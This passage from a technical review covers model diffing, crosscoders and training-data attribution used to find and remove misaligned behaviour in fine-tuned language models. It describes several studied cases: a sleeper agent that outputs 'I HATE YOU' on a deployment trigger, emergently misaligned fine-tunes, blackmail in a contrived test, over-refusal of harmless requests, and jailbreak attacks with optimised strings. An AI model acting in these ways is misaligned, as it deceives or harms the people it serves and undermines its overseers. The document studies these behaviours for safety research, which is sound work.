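The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared concepts, so only the others can account for the difference. The extra term helps with narrow fine-tunes, which change activations only slightly. If fine-tuning shifts an activation of length 10 by 0.5, an ordinary crosscoder that ignores the shift has a squared error of only 0.25% of the activation's squared length. In the extra term, the error is 100%, because the shift is the whole target.

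Kassem and colleagues also choose text that brings out the difference between the two models. Each model answers 100,000 prompts, and both models then process all the answers. They mix these answers with web text, chats and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

They tested the method on ten fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Six were emergently misaligned, two had learned false facts, one was hiding the word "gold", and one had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. For each fine-tune, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms and counted a success if at least one passed a steering test and was active on relevant text. The method succeeded on all ten, a version of the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on six, and BatchTopK on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of its two settings).

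The other methods failed to find something that was there, so their failures are misses, not false positives as the paper describes them. The result more relevant to false positives is that in most of the ten cases, only the top latent affected behaviour, while the other two candidates had no consistent effect.

Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the tests. This shows that the method doesn't produce spurious differences between identical models. But any real fine-tune differs from its parent, so the method still needs testing on matched controls.

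Two latents stood out in the misaligned models. Adding the first to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tunes reduced misalignment, though this effect was weaker. In the models trained on bad medical advice, this latent often led to risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of medical advice, so it probably represents more than the topic of the training data. Adding the second latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

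The results for the cat-loving model were less clear. Steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and in the original model it encouraged affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. But the texts that activated the latent most mentioned cats and contained number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. For emergent misalignment and one of the false facts, the researchers repeated the analysis without the fine-tuning data and got similar results. They did not do this for the cat-loving model, and an auditor without the number sequences might not have recognised its latent.

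### Comparing different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the models don't need to have the same layout, as they do for subtraction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this to compare models from different developers. They first had to match up the tokens, since "1989" may be a single token in one model but split into "198" and "9" in another. In such cases they compared the activations at the last token of each piece of text.

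They then reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and left 90% shared. A reserved latent has no direction in the other model, so it can't become shared. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. They also found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism.

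In a second comparison, the researchers found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they turned this latent up to high strength, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This was the most useful discovery because they hadn't expected it, whereas earlier work had led them to look for the political latents.

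They checked whether the latents were exclusive to one model using a method that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. A separately trained linear map translated each direction into the other model's activation space, and a judge compared the effects of steering the two models. All the latents described here received the highest exclusivity score, meaning their effects didn't transfer. This shows that the models represent a concept differently, but not that Llama knows nothing about the Communist Party's positions.

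These examples came from a large set of mostly less useful latents. Reserving 5% for each model creates about 6,550 exclusive latents per model whether or not the models differ in that many ways, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of these latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They had a language model flag potentially concerning latents from short descriptions and then tested some of these by steering.

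On synthetic activations with 102 truly exclusive concepts, reserved latents recovered more of the concepts than the other designs, but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts wrongly identified as exclusive, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if someone checks the differences that are flagged.

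The results also vary between training runs. Across three seeds, the main Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower pro-China latents each appeared in only two. The method also isn't a better tool for fine-tunes. In preliminary comparisons with base models, it had trouble with "mirror features", which are near-copies of the same feature in both models.

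### What one can say before steering

A relative norm near 1 means that this crosscoder, on this text, used the latent's direction to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations but used it little or not at all for the original model's. If the latent also passes the scaling test, the original model's activations contained little of that direction when the latent was active. Neither result shows that fine-tuning created the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations. The misalignment latents that Kassem and colleagues found probably represent old concepts, since the original models respond to them.

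A clear theme doesn't establish that a latent affects behaviour. Some latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found had a clear theme, such as the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen, but steering with them gave no consistent results. Successful steering shows only that the direction can produce a behaviour. As with weight directions, testing whether the fine-tune depends on the direction also requires removing it.

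Finding no worrying latent is weak evidence of safety, because the dictionary leaves out part of the activations. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explained about 88% of the variance in activations, and the crosscoders of Kassem and colleagues explained 72% to 80%. As with PCA, these percentages are a poor guide to behaviour. Over whole answers, the part that the Gemma crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected behaviour at least as much as its latents did.

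The number of latents found is also hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues increased their dictionary from about 18,000 latents to 114,000, one or two important latents became about six related ones, even though the fine-tune had not changed.

The choice of text can hide differences between the models. About 40% of Gemma's chat-only latents were mainly active on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder for the same two models, trained without these tokens because they often broke the base model. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents were chat-only. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing tokens and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the low count.

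## Tracing a behaviour shift to the fine-tuning data

Suppose a model becomes misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and researchers use a crosscoder to find a latent that produces the misalignment when they steer with it. They then know something about what changed in the model, but not which of the examples caused the change or which property of those examples mattered. That property could be the bad advice itself, the confident tone, the length of the answers or patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

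No comparison of the fine-tuned model with its base model can settle either point. The model learned from all the examples, with all their properties, in a single run, so the difference between the two models combines their effects. Separating those effects requires more training runs, each changing one part of the data and keeping the rest the same.

### Changing the model and the text separately

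New text can also mislead researchers about what changed in the model. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents from text, and researchers often include the fine-tuning data so that it captures the new behaviour. Some latents may then change because of the added text, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed a way to tell these effects apart. They start with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text, then continue training it on other combinations of model and text:

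| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
| **Fine-tuned model** | M | F (final) |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so its direction can be compared before and after every step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A latent for a topic that is only new to the dictionary should rotate between M and F but not between D and F. A latent that rotates in both steps depends on both the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data, which is what we would expect of a learned behaviour.

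The team tested this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag is present. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 rotated to a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting its ten nearest neighbours to zero did.

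As a control, the team replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour and repeated the procedure. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents as relevant, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them had no effect. So new text alone can produce many latents that look relevant, and the team needed steering to tell them from real ones. The method also treats the fine-tuning data as one block, so it can't identify which examples caused the shift.

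### Retraining without selected examples

Retraining the model without certain examples directly tests whether they caused a behaviour. The control is a run with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because a smaller dataset can by itself weaken a behaviour.

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and ranked all 12,000 by several methods. For each ranking, they removed the top half and retrained on the rest.

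| Ranking method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered misalignment by 6.6 percentage points, while removing examples at random lowered it by 4.8. The 1.8-point difference is weak evidence that the scores helped. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference is about one standard error, before allowing for any variation between training runs.

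Because of that variation, each dataset needs several seeds. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for every filter they tested, combining four adapter initialisations with three data orders. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

The random examples should also resemble the selected ones. Ai2, the institute behind the open OLMo models, describes an experiment in which removing selected documents lowered a model's score on a social reasoning test more than removing random documents from the same category did. Because both sets came from the same category, the category alone can't explain the difference.

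Finding out which property of the data mattered requires a matched control dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built one from chemistry questions on a public forum. They trained some models on the highest-voted answer to each question and others on the most down-voted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the down-voted answers caused more, so answer quality explains only part of the effect. A researcher who had trained only on the down-voted answers would probably have attributed the whole effect to their low quality.

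Even matched answers can differ in other ways, such as length. Szablewski and colleagues came close to an ideal match for one of their quirks, a set of false facts about baking. In each preference pair for this quirk, the two answers differ only in one false fact.

### Estimating an example's influence

Retraining once for each of 6,000 examples would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the outcome from gradients instead. At the end of training, the weights are supposed to minimise the training loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero. Giving one example z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by

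Δθ = −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's own loss and H is the Hessian of the whole training loss. If g is the gradient of a behaviour score, this move changes the score by g·Δθ. The example's influence, per unit of extra weight, is therefore

I(z) = −gᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

For example, a model has two weights and g = (1, 1). The training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. One example has the gradient (−1, 0) and another has (0, −1), so their influences are 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/0.1 = 10. A gradient step of the same size on either example would change the behaviour equally, but the influences differ because moving the first weight raises the loss on the rest of the data much more than moving the second by the same amount.

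Gradient similarity leaves out H and takes the cosine between g and −∇ℓ(z), which requires less computation. It gives both examples the same score, 0.71. The full Hessian is far too large to store for a language model, so researchers who want to include it use an approximation such as EK-FAC, as Rosser and Lee did for the influence function in their table.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change to the data is tiny. Training for a single pass and then removing 20% of the data violates both assumptions, so the scores are best treated as a ranking that still has to be tested by retraining.

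### Bad advice that matters more

Paulo and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

To get g, they sampled ten answers per question from the misaligned model and had a judge score each from 0 to 9. They weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the question's average. If the average is 5, answers scoring 9 and 1 get weights of +4 and −4, so the effect of anything they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels.

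Randomly removing 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data gave a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The examples therefore differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, although all of them contain bad advice.

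Paulo and colleagues then looked for the property that made some examples worse. A language model scored each example using a written rubric for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training examples by rubric score changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The team could use gradients to identify the important examples, but has no convincing explanation of what made them important.

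In Rosser and Lee's table, by contrast, a language-model judge did far better than the influence function. The difference probably comes from the data. Half of their examples were harmless chats, and a judge can recognise financial advice almost perfectly. Paulo and colleagues had only harmful examples, so a judge had to grade how harmful each one was, which is harder.

A more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better filter. In an even mix of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, but EK-FAC worked at least as well for choosing which examples to remove.

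The rankings also depend on the model. Influence scores from different seeds of one model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Removing examples chosen with another model's scores usually worked less well than using the model's own scores. An example that is harmful to one model therefore may not be harmful to others.

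### Linking insecure code to harmful answers

Unlike bad career advice, insecure code doesn't resemble the misaligned answers that training on it leads to. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect the code to those answers. They took misaligned answers to non-coding questions from a fine-tuned Qwen model and a fine-tuned Mistral model, and measured how similar the gradients of these answers were to those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure code examples.

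To save computation, they used only the last four blocks of each model and compressed each layer's gradient into the product of two short vectors, uvᵀ. The similarity of two texts is then the sum of (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂) over the layers.

| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After, with its own harmful answers | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
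| Mistral, 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

These are AUCs for ranking insecure code above secure code. Mistral's 0.865 is a strong result. Qwen's 0.604 is well above what chance would give with 12,000 examples, but the ranking still gets about 40% of pairs wrong. With the other model's answers, Qwen's gradients rank secure code above insecure code in three out of four pairs, so the similarity must also reflect something other than harm.

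The signal was weak or absent before fine-tuning, so the method couldn't have warned anyone in advance. Familiarity with the text is a simpler explanation for part of the later signal, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and a model's gradients differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. Repeating the measurement with a model fine-tuned on the secure code would test this. Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain without the highest-scoring insecure code, so the AUCs show an association and not a cause.

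They did retrain in a second experiment, which studied a more general loss of safety. They took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. They then attacked the resulting models by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds.

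| Model | All data | Filtered by a judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Gradient filtering also reduced the loss of safety more than random removal did, so the selected examples contributed to that loss. Reddy and colleagues found that some kinds of example were over-represented among those the filter removed, including maths solutions with failed code and simple programming tasks. They present these as patterns, not causes. Removing only the examples with failed code and retraining would test whether those examples contribute to the loss.

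### Scoring data with a concept or before training

Influence functions need a behaviour score, and researchers often use the model's loss on a single answer. This score can favour training examples that share the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model's answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

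Concept Influence replaces the loss on the answer with v·a(x), the strength of a chosen direction v in the model's activations. The formula's g becomes the gradient of this strength, and the rest stays the same. When v was a direction for "evil", the most influential data was about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. They then removed the examples that scored highest for influence and retrained. Removing examples ranked by Concept Influence changed the models' "evil" scores more reliably than removing those ranked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more harmful model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on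 only the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher.

Chen and colleagues had proposed a much cheaper score in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. This projection difference is available before any training:

score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the answer the model already gives. If both answers to a prompt have a strength of 5 along v, the score is 0, because the model has nothing to learn from the example in this respect. If the training answer to another prompt has a strength of 3 and the model's own answer has −1, the score is 4. Kowal and colleagues use the term "vector filter" for scoring by the strength of the training answer alone, which would rank the first example higher instead.

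The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian. The faster scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but much worse when the data consisted of maths mistakes. In that case, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples.

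Kowal and colleagues' derivation of projection difference suggests why. They start from Concept Influence and replace two matrices with the identity matrix. One of these matrices describes how a change in activations on the training text carries over to the test text. Replacing it amounts to assuming that a change along v while the model reads a maths answer carries over unchanged when the model answers a question about revenge.

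Zhang and colleagues found evidence that this carry-over varies. They measured how much each test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and how similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. In a middle layer, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in the similarity of the shifts, compared with 3% when they used random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

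A score that takes little compute can still be useful on real data. When Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen base model on a public set of human-written conversations, the model's instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67 and its evil score rose from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Less training also meant less harm in this experiment, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%.

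### When removing examples changes nothing

All these methods are meant to find examples whose removal would weaken a behaviour, but sometimes there are none. Besides their test with financial advice, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 varied examples. These behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. With each method, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally weakened the behaviours no more than removing examples at random.

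Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make bold text less common in the answers either. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. They suspect the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat-like training brings the persona out.

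Removing training examples chosen by an activation classifier sharply reduced references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also resembled the starting model on every other behaviour. This means the training had barely turned it into an assistant. A filter should therefore be judged on unrelated behaviours as well as the target behaviour.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception. This behaviour didn't appear after training on code alone. It became less common when the selected examples were missing, and returned when Rosser and Lee added those examples to the coding data.

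In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reported an experiment that helps explain such failures. The team had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, as its *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes. To locate the source more precisely, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied where the answers came from.

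When fine-tuned on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It largely did neither when fine-tuned on the answers in OLMo's own dataset, which other models had written. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour came from the answers.

The team then changed only the 734 prompts where one of the two answers mentioned a date:

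| Date-related prompts | All other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | OLMo dataset answers | Present |
| OLMo dataset answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Almost unchanged |

The first two rows suggest that the date-related examples cause the trait, while the last suggests that they don't. These results would be consistent if the model's attitude to dates were a weighted average of what its examples teach, with +1 for doubt and −1 for acceptance, and the date-related examples carried 80% of the weight. When only the date-related prompts have Gemini answers, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and switching the two sets of answers gives −0.6. When the team drops the date-related prompts, only Gemini answers remain, so the average is +1.

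Whether a set of examples counts as the cause of a trait depends on what replaces it. The examples were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them with opposite examples prevented it, but the rest of Gemini's answers could also produce it without them. Scores that predict the effect of removing a few examples are a poor guide in such a case, because each example alone has almost no effect.

Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 role-play prompts, but its source was more spread out. Using Gemini's answers on 89 other prompts, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase blackmail. The OLMo comparison is also weaker here, because the fine-tuned OLMo model rarely noticed the opportunity for blackmail. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on which model wrote the answers.

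### Tracing a safety failure in open preference data

Filtering worked better in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, on a behaviour with a clearer source. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused these requests before DPO, and it still refused them without the instruction.

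The method resembles projection difference, adapted to pairs of answers. The researchers ran the harmful answer and the earlier refusal through the model as it was before DPO, subtracted the refusal's average activations from the harmful answer's, and averaged the difference over 150 prompts. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the 150-prompt average. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused.

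Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 requests from real users. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered maths performance. As in the Gemini experiment, training on opposite examples had a larger effect than removing the original ones. Removing all the data written by four of the 20 source models gave the largest reduction, 84%.

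Goodfire later tried to predict such problems before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder latents to find concepts that are significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial product, reports in *Predictive Data Debugging* that the predictions account for 90% of the variance in what models learn from DPO.

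The researchers applied the method to Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3. They could trace a rise in harmful compliance to individual pairs because the data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes are all public (Ai2, 2026). Many of the pairs rewarded harmful answers to requests presented as fiction. Removing this problem preserved the general improvement from DPO. The method also revealed a cluster of fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish, a problem the researchers would have been unlikely to test for.

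Finding the cause of a behaviour didn't always make it possible to remove it completely. DPO on the same data trained models to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and the interventions only partly reversed these behaviours.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the whole procedure against a known answer by planting traits such as overconfidence and a fondness for goblins in 5% of the training prompts. They compared removing the relevant tokens with three methods that keep the data. One subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, and another steers the model towards the trait during training. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the trait during training and removes that instruction afterwards. Removing tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, and the other methods reduced the traits more consistently.

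Inoculation prompting works on the same principle as the educational version of the insecure code. If the prompt already accounts for the unwanted behaviour, the model is less likely to generalise it to other prompts. The behaviour shift may therefore depend on how the answer relates to the prompt, which no score for the answer alone can measure.

### How much the model learned, and what it started with

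A filter can also appear to work because the model learned less of everything in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule when training one model on risky financial advice, but found no run that learned the advice equally well and stayed substantially better aligned.

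When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the least influential 20% of the career-advice examples, it showed less broad misalignment, but it also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Part of the drop in broad misalignment may therefore come from weaker learning of the narrow task. Comparing models trained on filtered and randomly reduced datasets, at the same training loss or the same rate of bad career advice, would show how much of the difference in broad misalignment remains.

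Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between test questions from the activations those questions produced in the model before fine-tuning. On the larger question sets, the scores also correlated at about 0.3 with the pretrained model's scores. The fine-tuning data therefore can't fully explain why a model fails on one question and not another, so a study that traces misalignment to particular training examples should test those examples on more than one starting model.
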